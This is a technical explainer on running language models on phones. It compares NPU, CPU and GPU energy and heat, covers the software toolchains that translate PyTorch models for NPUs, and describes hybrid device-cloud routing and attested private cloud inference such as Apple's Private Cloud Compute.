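With GENIE, the NPU used about a third of the CPU's energy in prefill and more than three times the CPU's energy in decode. Poor default settings explain part of the decode figure. The CPU checks too rarely whether the NPU has finished, so the NPU stays active longer than necessary. Tuning these checks, the NPU's sleep timer and the CPU's clock speed cut decode energy by 53 percent but made decode 14 percent slower. If the same saving held on the OnePlus 15, GENIE would still need about 150 mJ per token.

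MLLM, an open-source program, used slightly less energy for decoding on the NPU than the CPU did, so high decode energy isn't inherent in the NPU. But it achieved this by rounding activations to 16-bit integers, which made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Its perplexity was 23.0, compared with 18.1 for llama.cpp on the CPU (lower is better).

Other tests also suggest that using an NPU doesn't automatically save energy. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* reports that an ordinary Llama model drew more power on a phone's NPU than on its CPU, whereas a diffusion model, which gives the NPU more parallel work, drew less. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) reports that on Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, the CPU alone used 1.84 times as much energy as a system that carefully divided the work between the CPU and the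 Neural Engine. A naive division used 3.89 times as much energy as the careful one, and therefore more than the CPU alone.

### What a reply costs in battery

The share of the battery that a job uses is

share of battery = energy per token × tokens / battery capacity

In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 2.5-1.5B on the GPU of a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra to generate the same 646-token essay 20 times. Decoding used 146 mJ per token. At that rate, all 12,920 tokens used about 1,890 joules, or 2.7 percent of the roughly 69,000 joules in the phone's 5,000 mAh battery.

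The phone's battery indicator fell by 7 percent over 20 prompts, but energy use excluding prefill accounts for only about 2.7 percent. Prefill was extremely slow with the settings used, taking 91 seconds per prompt. At the phone's average draw of 1.6 watts, prefill for 20 prompts adds about 2,900 joules, or 4.2 percent of the battery's capacity, which brings the total to 6.9 percent.

Energy per token therefore has to be counted separately for the two phases. The next table does this for the OnePlus 15, using llama.cpp figures for the CPU and GENIE figures for the NPU. It assumes that energy per token stays the same for longer prompts.

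| Request | CPU only | NPU only | NPU for prefill, CPU for decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-token prompt, 256-token reply | 29 J | 83 J | 26 J |
| 4,000-token prompt, 50-token reply | 65 J | 38 J | 27 J |

A hundred requests of the first kind would use about 4 percent of a 69,000-joule battery on the CPU and 12 percent on the NPU, not counting the screen. The NPU alone uses less energy than the CPU alone only if the prompt is more than about 24 times as long as the reply, which is true of summarizing a long document but not of chatting. Dividing the work between them looks best in both cases, though the figures don't account for transferring the KV cache from one processor to the other.

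Running the chip more slowly also saves energy. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EnerInfer*, note that phones run the NPU and memory at top speed during decode, although people read only about 4.8 tokens per second on average. Reducing the speed by 20 percent produced 40 percent more tokens per joule used by the NPU and memory. The whole device saved at most 11 percent, because its other components still draw power. With default settings, polishing text on the phone used about 1.4 times as much of the phone's power as sending it to a server.

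### How much heat a phone can shed

A phone without a fan loses heat only through its surface, so the surface has to be warmer than the air. Pu and Wu (2023), in *Investigating Skin Temperature-Based Overheating in mmWave Smartphones*, measured how much warmer on a Google Pixel 5. Once temperatures had settled, each watt raised the surface by about 5 °C. The most power the phone can use continuously is therefore

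maximum power = (surface limit − air temperature) / 5 °C per watt

Zou and colleagues give 42 °C as the comfort limit for the back of a phone. *How Much of Wireless Rate Can Smartphones Support in 5G Networks?* (2018) gives 45 °C as the temperature at which skin contact is likely to cause a low-temperature burn. With a 42 °C limit, the Pixel could use 4 watts in a 22 °C room but only 1.4 watts on a 35 °C day. This power has to run the screen and radio as well as the AI model. Larger phones can shed somewhat more heat.

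Multiplying energy per token by tokens per second gives the power used in the OnePlus 15 tests. GENIE drew about 8 watts in prefill and 7 in decode, and the CPU drew more than 5 in decode. The phone could run at these levels only because its body takes time to warm up. Zou and colleagues report that the surface of a phone running at top speed can pass 42 °C within 100 seconds and 45 °C within 200.

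Short benchmarks end before a phone gets hot enough to slow down. A 256-token reply at 23 tokens per second takes 11 seconds. To make the comparison fair, Cai and colleagues cooled each phone's battery below 28 °C before they started, and no phone slowed down. Their speeds therefore apply to a cool phone handling one request, and a phone agent that works for ten minutes would probably be slower.

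### Twenty replies in a row

Phones throttle, or lower their clock speeds, when they get too hot. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested for throttling by running Qwen 2.5-1.5B on each device 20 times, with one-second breaks between runs.

| Device | Processor | Fastest run | Sustained speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | GPU | 40.5 tokens/s | 23.7 tokens/s |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | GPU | 12.2 tokens/s | 10.4 tokens/s |
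| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | NPU | 6.9 tokens/s | 6.9 tokens/s |
| Laptop on battery | NVIDIA RTX 4050 GPU | 139 tokens/s | 132 tokens/s |

The iPhone lost about 40 percent of its top speed within three runs, or less than two minutes. The Samsung appeared steadier, but the team had turned its screen off and split the prompt into small pieces to keep it cool. The phone had throttled much more in earlier runs without those settings.

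Neither phone used its NPU, so the experiment can't show whether a phone's NPU would have held its speed better. The Hailo-10H held its speed, but it was slow from the start. Its power figure of 1.87 watts is doubtful, because the same paper gives the idle power of the board and accelerator as about 3.5 watts. The sensor must have missed part of the system, perhaps the accelerator.

Murthy and colleagues made the most direct comparison. After 15 minutes of continuous questions about pictures, the Snapdragon's CPU had reached 82 °C and throttled, while the NPU had settled at 66 °C and kept its speed.

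Throttling also tends to start late. *ThermE* (2026) describes an edge chip that ran an 8-billion-parameter model at normal clock speeds until the chip reached about 98 °C, close to its limit. Zou and colleagues' system instead predicts the surface temperature up to 21 seconds ahead and reduces the speed early.

### What vapor chambers and fans change

Without something to spread the heat, a phone gets hottest right above the chip, and that spot reaches the temperature limit while the rest of the surface is still cool. A vapor chamber spreads the heat so that more of the surface can give it off. It doesn't remove the limit, because the heat still has to pass from the surface into the air.

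The benefit of a vapor chamber shows up only in long tests. Tom's Guide's *iPhone 17 Pro Max sustained performance tested* compared the Pro Max, which has a vapor chamber, with the thinner iPhone Air. In a 20-minute stress test, the Pro Max scored 65.2 percent for stability, a measure of how well a phone maintains its speed, and the Air scored 65.1 percent. After 40 minutes, the scores were 68.4 percent for the Pro Max and 58.8 percent for the Air. The Pro Max also has an aluminum body that helps with cooling, so the vapor chamber may account for only part of the difference. Apple has since given the iPhone 18 Pro a vapor chamber with three times the surface area.

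A fan raises the thermal limit by moving more air. Siddiqui (2026), in *Your next Android flagship might just get a cooling fan built in*, cites a leaker's claim that last year's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 with a fan beats the new Extreme chip without one in long gaming sessions. If that is right, adding a fan improves sustained performance more than a year of chip design does.

### Will separate NPUs last?

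Triggs describes Arm's argument that CPUs with SME2 matrix instructions could take over much of the NPU's work. The measurements support this argument for decode, where the CPU is already fast and fairly energy-efficient without SME2.

In prefill, however, even the full 1.7-fold gain that Arm promises would take the OnePlus 15's CPU from 300 to about 510 tokens per second, roughly a third of what its NPU reaches with GENIE. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because Qualcomm designs its own CPU cores.

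The GPU is arguably a better all-rounder. On the OnePlus 15, it was nearly as fast as the CPU in decode and 2.5 times as fast in prefill, and phone makers are now adding matrix units that should make it faster. But the GPU also has to draw the screen, and Zou and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei, argue that running a model on it can make the display stutter. They also argue that NPUs are much more energy-efficient, and say that most commercial on-device systems use the NPU for these reasons.

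Chipmakers usually defend the NPU in a similar way, saying it is for work that runs continuously at low power. The evidence for this is good for images, where the NPU was faster and cooler, and for reading long prompts, but poor for writing text, where GENIE used more energy than the CPU or GPU. On Qualcomm's phones, the lightest continuous jobs run on the Sensing Hub's tiny NPUs, so those jobs don't justify a large NPU.

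Apple strengthened the AI hardware in the A20 Pro's CPU, GPU and NPU. The NPU will probably keep handling camera processing, speech and long prompts, while the CPU or GPU generates the replies. Better NPU software could still change that, since decoding with MLLM on the NPU already used slightly less energy than decoding on the CPU.

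## The software between a model and an NPU

An NPU can't run a model in the form its developers wrote it. Most researchers write models in PyTorch, a Python library, and a series of tools has to translate each model into instructions for a particular chip. A model can lose most of the NPU's speed advantage during this translation, sometimes without any error message.

### From PyTorch to the chip

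Suppose a developer has a PyTorch model that tags photos and wants to run it on the NPU of an Android phone. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the main steps in Meta's open-source framework of the same name. Other toolchains work in much the same way.

The developer first exports the model. A tool traces the Python code and records each operator in a graph that no longer needs Python. ExecuTorch also breaks complicated operators into simpler ones from a list of fewer than 300, so chipmakers have fewer to support. Export often fails if the model's next step depends on its data, as in "if the photo is blurry, run three extra layers", and the developer then has to rewrite that part. Tracing can also accidentally limit the model to inputs of the same size as the sample. Apple's *Meet Core AI* shows how to convert a model that plays the game Snake, using a sample with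 five moves. The developer has to mark the number of moves as variable, or the converted model would accept only five.

The next step is quantization. Many NPUs run fastest when both the weights and the activations are integers, so the developer runs sample photos through the model to find the usual range of each set of activations. If the samples are all daylight photos, a night photo may produce values outside that range, and the NPU will clip them. Qualcomm's GENIE uses one fixed scale for a whole grid of activations, which can have 262,144 numbers, so a single extreme value makes the scale coarser for all of them. Cai and colleagues found that switching GENIE's activations from floating-point numbers to 16-bit integers made two Llama models more than twice as fast, but raised perplexity by 21 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model and 5 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one.

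The tool then checks which operators the NPU's software supports and splits the graph into pieces. The NPU runs the pieces it can, and the CPU usually runs the rest, which is called fallback. Fallback is easy to miss because the model still works. According to PyTorch's *Op support*, ExecuTorch's connection to Apple's Core ML only warns about an unsupported operator, unless the developer has asked for the conversion to fail.

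The chipmaker's compiler turns the parts of the model assigned to the NPU into instructions for one generation of chip. Google's guide to its LiteRT framework lists separate runtime libraries for five generations of Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU, plus one each for Google, Samsung and MediaTek chips. When the chipmaker's tools fail, outsiders can do little to fix them. Nachin and colleagues tried to prepare three language models with Qualcomm's tools, but errors stopped them on two.

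Finally, the developer packages the model with the app. The developer can compile the model in advance for each chip and have Google Play send every phone the right file, or ship one general file that the phone compiles itself, which makes the first start slow. In Google's example, an image classifier took 7.5 seconds and 1.5 GB of memory to load when the phone compiled it, but 0.2 seconds and 0.36 GB once the phone had saved the compiled version. The phone has to compile the model again after an Android update or a new version of the chipmaker's compiler. Apple's compiled files likewise work only on the device and operating system version that produced them.

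### One unsupported operator in every layer

Suppose the photo model has 30 layers, and each contains one operator that the NPU doesn't support. The tool has to split the graph into 31 NPU pieces with 30 CPU pieces between them. Each layer needs one transfer to the CPU and one back to the NPU, so each photo needs 60 transfers.

Suppose the unsupported operator takes 0.1 milliseconds on the CPU, the rest of the layer takes 0.3 milliseconds on the CPU or 0.1 on the NPU, and each transfer between the two processors takes 0.1.

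| Time for 30 layers | CPU only | NPU with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported operators | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Everything else | 9 ms | 3 ms |
| Transfers | none | 6 ms |
| Total | 12 ms | 12 ms |

The NPU does its share of the work three times as fast, but the app runs no faster overall. Even an infinitely fast NPU would only cut the total to 9 milliseconds, because the work outside the NPU takes that long.

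The transfer time of 0.2 milliseconds per layer in this example is an assumption. Cai and colleagues measured 20 to 30 microseconds for a round trip between the CPU and NPU, so most of the assumed time would have to come from copying and rearranging data, which can easily take that long. GENIE runs the whole model on the NPU and reached 1,464 tokens per second in prefill on the OnePlus 15. MNN uses the same Qualcomm kernels but leaves attention on the CPU, and it reached only 701 tokens per second, even though attention itself took about 1 percent of its running time. Cai and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to calls between the processors and to converting data between layouts.

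Fallback can make a model run slower than it would on the CPU alone. Nachin and colleagues tested a vision transformer, an image model with the same kind of layers as a language model, on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. ExecuTorch ran all of it on the NPU in 3.8 milliseconds. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime took 176 milliseconds with the NPU and 84 without it, while Google's LiteRT took 91 with the NPU and 116 without it. Both ran only a small part of the graph on the NPU.

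Google's results look much better. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Peak Performance on Qualcomm NPU with LiteRT*, report that LiteRT supports 90 operators on Qualcomm's NPU and ran 64 of 72 test models entirely on it. Each team was testing its own framework, and a vision transformer converted from PyTorch may contain operators that Google's 72 models don't. Developers can't predict from either result how a particular model will run, so they have to test it.

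The number of pieces a model is split into is also a poor guide to its speed. When Nachin and colleagues ran the vision transformer on the phone's GPU, unsupported operators split the GPU's share of the work into 25 pieces. Copying data between processors took only 5 to 6 percent of the time, while the operators that fell back to the CPU took about 29 percent.

Developers can often avoid fallback by replacing the unsupported operator with supported ones. For example, Apple's new framework, Core AI, can't convert PyTorch's remainder operation, so Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO object-detection models, replaces it with x − s × floor(x/s). Apple also lets developers write their own conversions, but these rely on private interfaces that may change without notice, according to Apple's *Custom Op Lowering*.

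### Who controls the tools

The table lists the main toolchains in late 2026. ONNX is a common file format for models, and ONNX Runtime is the program that runs them.

| Toolchain | Who controls it | Which chips it reaches | What is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core ML | Apple | Apple CPUs, GPUs and Neural Engines | compiler and runtime |
| Core AI (June 2026) | Apple | Apple silicon only | compiler and runtime; the PyTorch converter is public |
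| LiteRT | Google | most CPUs and phone GPUs; Google, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and Intel NPUs | GPU library and much of the chipmakers' NPU code |
| QNN | Qualcomm | Qualcomm chips | framework and kernels |
| NeuroPilot | MediaTek | MediaTek chips | NPU compiler and drivers |
| OpenVINO | Intel | mainly Intel CPUs, GPUs and NPUs | little except the NPU's firmware |
| Ryzen AI Software | AMD | AMD laptop chips | parts of the NPU compiler |
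| Windows ML with ONNX Runtime | Microsoft | PC chips whose makers supply a plug-in | Windows components and many plug-ins; ONNX Runtime is open |
| ExecuTorch | mainly Meta | 12 types of hardware, including Apple, Qualcomm and Arm NPUs | chipmakers' software underneath, such as QNN |
| llama.cpp | open-source community | most CPUs and GPUs; Hexagon NPUs | chipmakers' drivers |

Open frameworks often depend on closed code. LiteRT, for example, reaches Qualcomm's NPU through a plug-in that Qualcomm's *Run LiteRT Model on NPU* describes as proprietary. Apple runs its own AI features on Core AI, its successor to Core ML for newer kinds of models. Developers can read and change Core AI's code for converting PyTorch models, but not its code for dividing work among the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine.

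### Why phones have no CUDA

A researcher who invents a new operator can write a kernel for it in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and run it on almost any recent NVIDIA GPU. This works because one company makes all the hardware, not because CUDA is an industry standard. Android phones, however, have NPUs from several competing companies, with different instructions and memory layouts. Android Authority's *It's been 8 years of phone AI chips* (2026) adds that phone chipmakers offer high-level tools instead of the low-level access that CUDA provides.

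Google tried to hide the differences with the Neural Networks API (NNAPI), which arrived with Android 8.1 in 2017. An app passed its graph to NNAPI, and a driver from the chipmaker ran it. All drivers accepted the same commands, but their speed, reliability and supported operators varied. According to Esper, a device-management company, even two phones with the same chip could support different features, because chipmakers had to update the drivers and phone makers then had to include them.

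Google deprecated NNAPI in Android 15, which means it still exists but developers should stop using it. One reason, according to Google's *NNAPI Migration Guide*, is that transformers and image-generating diffusion models arrived so quickly that developers needed tools Google could update more often. Samsung also withdrew its Neural SDK, and MediaTek says in *Are there any official Android examples executing TFLite models using NNAPI* that version 9 of NeuroPilot will drop NNAPI.

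LiteRT is Google's replacement. Google updates the main program, and chipmakers supply plug-ins for their NPUs. LiteRT gives developers a common way to call an NPU but not to program one, so Android Authority is generous in considering it the closest thing phones have to CUDA. If a new model needs an operator that the plug-in lacks, the developer has to rewrite the model, accept fallback to another processor or wait for the chipmaker to add the operator.

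### Why many apps use the CPU or GPU

The simplest reason for developers to use the CPU or GPU instead of the NPU is that they can reach more phones. Every phone has a CPU, and Wang and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of Android devices can run AI models on the GPU. To support NPUs, a developer needs a different compiled file for each chip generation, and has to test all of them and still provide a CPU or GPU version for other phones.

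New models are also easier to run on a GPU than on an NPU. Core AI lets developers write their own GPU kernels in Metal, Apple's graphics and computing language, but Apple offers no equivalent for the Neural Engine. Getting a chatbot to run on an NPU may not be worth the extra work, since phone CPUs often generate text faster.

The NPU is more attractive for speech and video, where a model runs continuously. Google's *Building real-world on-device AI with LiteRT and NPU* describes two such products. Epic Games uses the NPU to animate a digital face from live video at up to 30 frames per second, and Argmax uses it for speech recognition. Argmax compiles its models in advance and delivers them through Google Play, so users don't have to wait for their phones to compile them.

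Qualcomm (2026) is also trying to bring existing CPU software to its NPU. In March 2026 it described a Hexagon version of XNNPACK, a library of fast kernels that LiteRT and ExecuTorch already use on CPUs. With it, developers who use those frameworks could get some of the NPU's speed without learning QNN.

### Models built into the operating system

App makers can avoid nearly all of this work by using a model that comes with the phone. The app sends text to a system service, which runs the model and returns the answer. Apple or Google has already converted, quantized and compiled the model for that phone.

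On iPhones that support Apple Intelligence, apps can use the 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core through Apple's Foundation Models framework, according to NineTwoThree's *WWDC 2026 and AI* (2026). Android has a similar service, AICore, which runs Google's Gemini Nano. In October 2026 apps could use it to summarize, proofread and rewrite text, describe images or answer their own prompts, but all these functions were still in beta, as Fora Soft's *Android neural networks explaining machine learning capabilities and practical applications* reports.

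Sharing one model between apps saves storage and memory. If ten apps each included their own 3-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, the models would take up 15 GB of storage, and running two of them at once would need 3 GB of DRAM for weights alone. A shared model needs 1.5 GB of storage and 1.5 GB of DRAM for its weights. The app maker also pays nothing for servers, so even a free app can offer summaries.

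In exchange, the app maker lets Apple or Google choose the model, the languages it supports, the requests it refuses and the phones that get it. An operating system update can replace the model, and prompts tuned for the old version may then work less well. Phones can also have different versions at the same time. Fora Soft lists the fourth version of Gemini Nano for the Pixel 11 series and the third for other Pixels, so an Android developer has to test prompts on both. Any rule that Apple or Google builds into the service applies to every app that uses it.

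Developers can still bring their own model, which lets them decide when it changes but makes the download larger. On Apple's platforms, they can convert a language model with Core AI and plug it into the Foundation Models framework, so an app can switch models and keep most of its code.

### Closed kernels or open ones

The main argument for closed, vendor-tuned software is speed. Chipmakers know details of their hardware that they don't publish, and their kernels use them. Nachin and colleagues compared three programs on the Galaxy S25 Ultra's NPU, using Llama 3.2 1B. These are the fastest runs, in tokens per second:

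| Program | Kernels | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuTorch | Qualcomm's, closed | 2,977 | 47 |
| Qualcomm's own runtime | Qualcomm's, closed | 2,392 | 53 |
| llama.cpp | its own, open | 374 | 26 |

ExecuTorch's result shows that the framework around the kernels doesn't have to be closed to be fast.

The open kernels are also much newer. Qualcomm engineers helped write llama.cpp's *Add experimental ggml-hexagon backend for the Hexagon NPU*, a code change from October 2025. llama.cpp added support for Hexagon's matrix unit in March 2026, in its *hexagon* update. Nachin and colleagues used software versions from the end of that month and suspected that some operators were still falling back to the CPU. Their figures probably understate what llama.cpp can do now.

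Open code is easier to repair. When Cai and colleagues ran llama.cpp on the NPU, two models produced useless output, and the team traced the fault to a memory transfer that read past the end of its data. Open kernels can be less reliable, as this bug shows, but the team could look for the cause itself. Nachin and colleagues could not do the same when rival programs outperformed ExecuTorch on some image models on the GPU, because the relevant Qualcomm and Google code is closed.

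Outsiders can also adapt open kernels to new kinds of models. In *Tandem*, Chen, Ni and colleagues worked with a model that replaces most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the text. They changed llama.cpp's Hexagon kernels and how llama.cpp saves those summaries. A phone agent then took 30 percent less time per step when it read the screen as text and 16 percent less when it used screenshots.

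Developers who use closed software often have to wait for the chipmaker to remove its limits. In 2025, Hao and colleagues had to bypass Qualcomm's QNN to give small groups of weights their own scaling factors. By spring 2026, ExecuTorch could use groups of 32 weights through QNN, so Qualcomm seems to have removed that limit.

Absar and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that a compiler can't merge hand-written library kernels because it can't analyze the code inside them, so data has to travel to DRAM and back between operators. Their partly open compiler, Hexagon-MLIR, generates a single kernel for a whole chain of operators. According to slides published by the open-source compiler project LLVM (2025), Hexagon-MLIR's early kernels reach up to 80 percent of the speed of hand-written ones. A kernel running at 80 percent speed takes 25 percent longer, but merging several operators could save more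 time than that by avoiding trips to DRAM.

An open framework with Qualcomm's closed kernels is currently the better choice for a common model on a recent Qualcomm phone. Open kernels make more sense for a new model design that QNN doesn't support yet, and Qualcomm's work on llama.cpp and Hexagon-MLIR suggests that it also sees a need for them.

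## Dividing work between the device and the cloud

When a request is too hard for the model on a phone, the phone can send it to a larger model on a server. Many products now use both, so their software has to choose which model handles each request, which developers call hybrid routing. Sending a request to a server normally gives up the privacy of on-device processing, so Apple and Google have built server systems meant to keep requests secret even from the company that runs the servers.

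### Four ways to route a request

The simplest rule assigns each feature to either the device or the cloud. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives two examples from Pixel phones, which use Google's servers to improve suggestions in the Magic Cue feature and to summarize recordings in more languages. This rule is easy to test and to explain to users, but it sends even simple requests to the server if their feature is assigned there.

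Before either model runs, a small, fast classifier can instead predict whether the local model can handle the request. It would keep "Tell Anna I'll be ten minutes late" on the phone and send a question about three rental contracts to the cloud. But a prompt can be harder than it looks. For example, "Is 2,147,483,647 prime?" is shorter than the message to Anna but harder to handle.

In a cascade, the local model handles every request first, and the software sends a request to the cloud only if the model's confidence appears low. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software can average the probabilities of the tokens the model chose and send the request to the cloud if the average falls below a threshold.

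The software can also split one task between the two models. For example, the local model might read a long document while the server model plans the work and writes the final answer.

### What a cascade costs

Every request in a cascade pays for a local attempt, and some also pay for the server:

expected cost = local cost + escalated share × cloud cost

expected delay = local delay + escalated share × cloud delay

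Suppose a server reply costs 100 units and takes 2 seconds, while a local reply costs 5 units and takes 3 seconds. If the phone tries every request first and sends 30 percent on to the server, the average cost is 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35 units, 65 percent less than sending everything to the server. The average delay rises from 2 seconds to 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 seconds, and the requests sent on to the server take 5 seconds each.

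A classifier that takes 0.1 seconds and sends the same 30 percent to the server would cut the average delay to 2.8 seconds, because those requests skip the local attempt. The classifier would have to choose without seeing the local model's answer.

Neither formula accounts for wrong answers. A model can assign a high probability to a false statement, because its probabilities reflect how likely the wording is, given its training, and not whether the statement is true. For example, a small model trained on text that often mentions Sydney near "Australia" may give a high probability to Sydney as the capital. The software then keeps the wrong answer on the phone, and the request still counts as a saving.

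Suppose the server model gets 5 percent of any group of requests wrong, while the local model keeps 700 requests and gets 70 of them wrong. Suppose also that the local model's confidence was just above the threshold for 40 of those 70 errors. The developer could catch them by raising the threshold, which would send 200 more requests to the server, including those 40.

| | Everything to the server | 70% kept local | 50% kept local |
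|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 100 | 35 | 55 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 requests | 50 | 85 | 55 |

In the last column, 30 of the 55 wrong answers are ones the on-device model gave with high confidence. Raising the threshold further would catch them only if it also sent most of the remaining requests to the server. The developer can estimate how common these errors are by also sending the server a small random sample of the requests the device keeps, though this costs money and reduces privacy.

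Few companies publish figures like these for their products. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes existing rules for sending requests to the larger model as brittle, and notes that studies report costs inconsistently.

### Two models working on one document

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) showed that splitting a task between a local model and a server model can save most of the server's cost without losing much accuracy. The tests used questions about long financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the server model and local models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

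In one experiment, a local model and a cloud model chatted freely, but only the local model could see the document. This cut the server bill by a factor of 30, but accuracy fell from 72.4 to 63.0 percent. The local model struggled with multi-step instructions and long texts. Splitting up the instructions raised its score on a simple extraction test by 56 points.

The improved method, called MinionS, avoids both problems. To find out what share of a company's revenue went on depreciation, it works like this:

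1. The server model, which hasn't seen the report, writes a short program that cuts the report into pieces and creates a simple job for each, such as "Extract the total revenue for 2015, or abstain if it isn't there."
2. The local model does the jobs in parallel. The software discards the pieces where it abstained and sends the other answers to the server, with supporting quotations.
3. The server model calculates the final answer or orders another round of jobs.

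| Method | Accuracy | Server cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.4% | 23.3 cents |
| 8-billion-parameter local model alone | 44.4% | 0 |
| Free chat | 63.0% | 0.8 cents |
| MinionS | 70.9% | 4.2 cents |

Narayan and colleagues summarize the last row as 97.9 percent of GPT-4o's performance at 18 percent of its cost. The local model alone gets 61 percent of GPT-4o's score, so a better comparison is how much of the remaining gap each method closes. MinionS closes about 95 percent and free chat about 66 percent.

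The study treats local computing as free, which is reasonable for a desktop but not for a phone. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, 23.3 cents pays for about 93,000 document tokens. The OnePlus 15's NPU would need about a minute to read them with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and more than five minutes with an 8-billion-parameter one if reading time grows in proportion to model size. The phone would probably get hot enough to slow down well before it finished. Narayan and colleagues didn't measure delay, but they calculated that under some conditions their methods take at most five times as long as using the server alone.

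MinionS isn't designed for privacy. The server never receives the whole document, but it receives the passages that matter most, which in a medical record may be the most sensitive ones.

### A request to Private Cloud Compute

A server can't compute on a prompt encrypted in the usual way, so it has to decrypt it first. Most AI providers only promise not to misuse what they can then see. Apple's alternative, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), lets the phone check which software a server is running before sending it any data.

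The check relies on remote attestation. When a server starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if any part of the code changes. It signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the chip. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the path of a request:

1. The phone prepares the prompt, the name of the model and a few settings. It adds a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
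2. A load balancer, which spreads work across the data center, offers the phone a small set of servers that are probably free. It can see which model the request needs, but not the prompt or who sent it.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its signed fingerprint with a public log of approved software. It rejects any server that doesn't match.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
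5. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the data.

Apple calls this processing stateless because the server keeps nothing about a request once it has replied. If a bug left request data on the server's disk, a restart would make it unreadable, since the security chip creates new encryption keys each time and doesn't save the old ones.

Apple's engineers can't log in to a running server or load debugging tools, even during an outage. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only measurements that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave them.

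The small set of servers in step 2 limits the damage from a break-in. If only 10 of 1,000 servers could read each request, an attacker who controlled one server could read at most about 1 percent of requests. The attacker also couldn't steer a particular person's requests to that server, because the load balancer doesn't know whose they are.

### The move to Google Cloud

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on servers Apple built around its own chips. Apple then extended it to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers to run its largest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles complex reasoning and agents that use tools. Apple's smaller server models still run on Apple silicon. In Apple's tests, graders' overall satisfaction with the Pro model was about 10 percent higher than with the ordinary server model for text, and 14 percent higher for understanding images.

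A request still follows much the same path, but more companies supply the hardware that protects it. Intel's processors use a feature called TDX to isolate the software in an encrypted virtual machine, and NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar protection. Google's Titan chip checks that each server starts correctly. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

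When Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs on Google Cloud, Apple no longer controls the building or makes the chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards the company added for this reason. A permanent ledger lists every Google Cloud machine in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered one. For parts that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's signing key would still need another's. Apple also keeps sole control over which PCC software its devices accept, so Google can't substitute its own.

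Apple announced the service before all these protections were in place, and said it would phase them in during a preview over the summer. The earliest requests to the new servers may therefore have had weaker protection than the full design provides.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced its own version of PCC, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs and shares many features with PCC, including a third-party relay, anonymous credentials and a ban on administrator access to user data. Pixel owners can see in their phone's network log when the phone has used the service.

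The biggest difference is how much of the system the phone itself checks. An iPhone directly checks the servers that can decrypt its request. In Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a Pixel sets up an encrypted connection with a front-end server and verifies that server. The front-end server then passes the request to other servers, including the ones that run the model. The phone relies on Google's internal system to check those servers and give them the keys they need to connect.

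| | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC in Google Cloud | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Apple silicon | Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs | AMD CPUs, Google TPUs |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple | Google |
| What outsiders can inspect | full software images, some source code | Apple promises full images; open-source host software | software fingerprints at launch; a tamper-proof software record since September 2026 |

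At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server programs but let only hired auditors see the programs. A fingerprint can show that a program has changed, but not what the program does. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that in September 2026 Google also published a tamper-proof record of its server software, an updated technical description and the results of a new audit.

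The service has so far erased everything after each task, but Google plans for future assistants to keep a memory of earlier conversations across a person's devices. The servers will store this memory in encrypted form, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. While a request runs, a protected server will temporarily decrypt the parts needed. If the system works as planned, Google still won't be able to read the stored memory. However, a break-in during a request could expose months of conversations instead of one prompt.

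Smaller companies can rent similar hardware. A journal app from sol pbc normally runs its model on the user's computer, but if the computer is too old, the user can pay to run the same model on an attested server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the app checks signed evidence from the server's AMD processor and NVIDIA GPU, and sends nothing if any check fails. The fingerprints it checks against are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them without releasing a new version to everyone.

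### What outsiders can verify, and what they have found

Researchers can download PCC's server software, run it on a Mac and confirm that it matches the public log. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a software image after adding its fingerprint to the log, so an iPhone may send data to software that no outsider has read yet. Apple can't secretly remove the log entry, so researchers would eventually discover any misconduct in the software.

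In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits judged the design far better than many others. It also noted that stateless processing requires Apple to use the system only for inference, because a model trained on requests would retain information from them. Apple says it doesn't train on users' personal data or interactions.

Users have to trust Apple and Google, which write the phone software that does the checking, because a dishonest or faulty update could skip it. They also have to trust the servers' hardware, which outsiders can't inspect as they can the software. For the servers it builds itself, Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, and an independent observer monitors the checks on arrival. Users also have to trust the relay company not to work with the operator to identify them.

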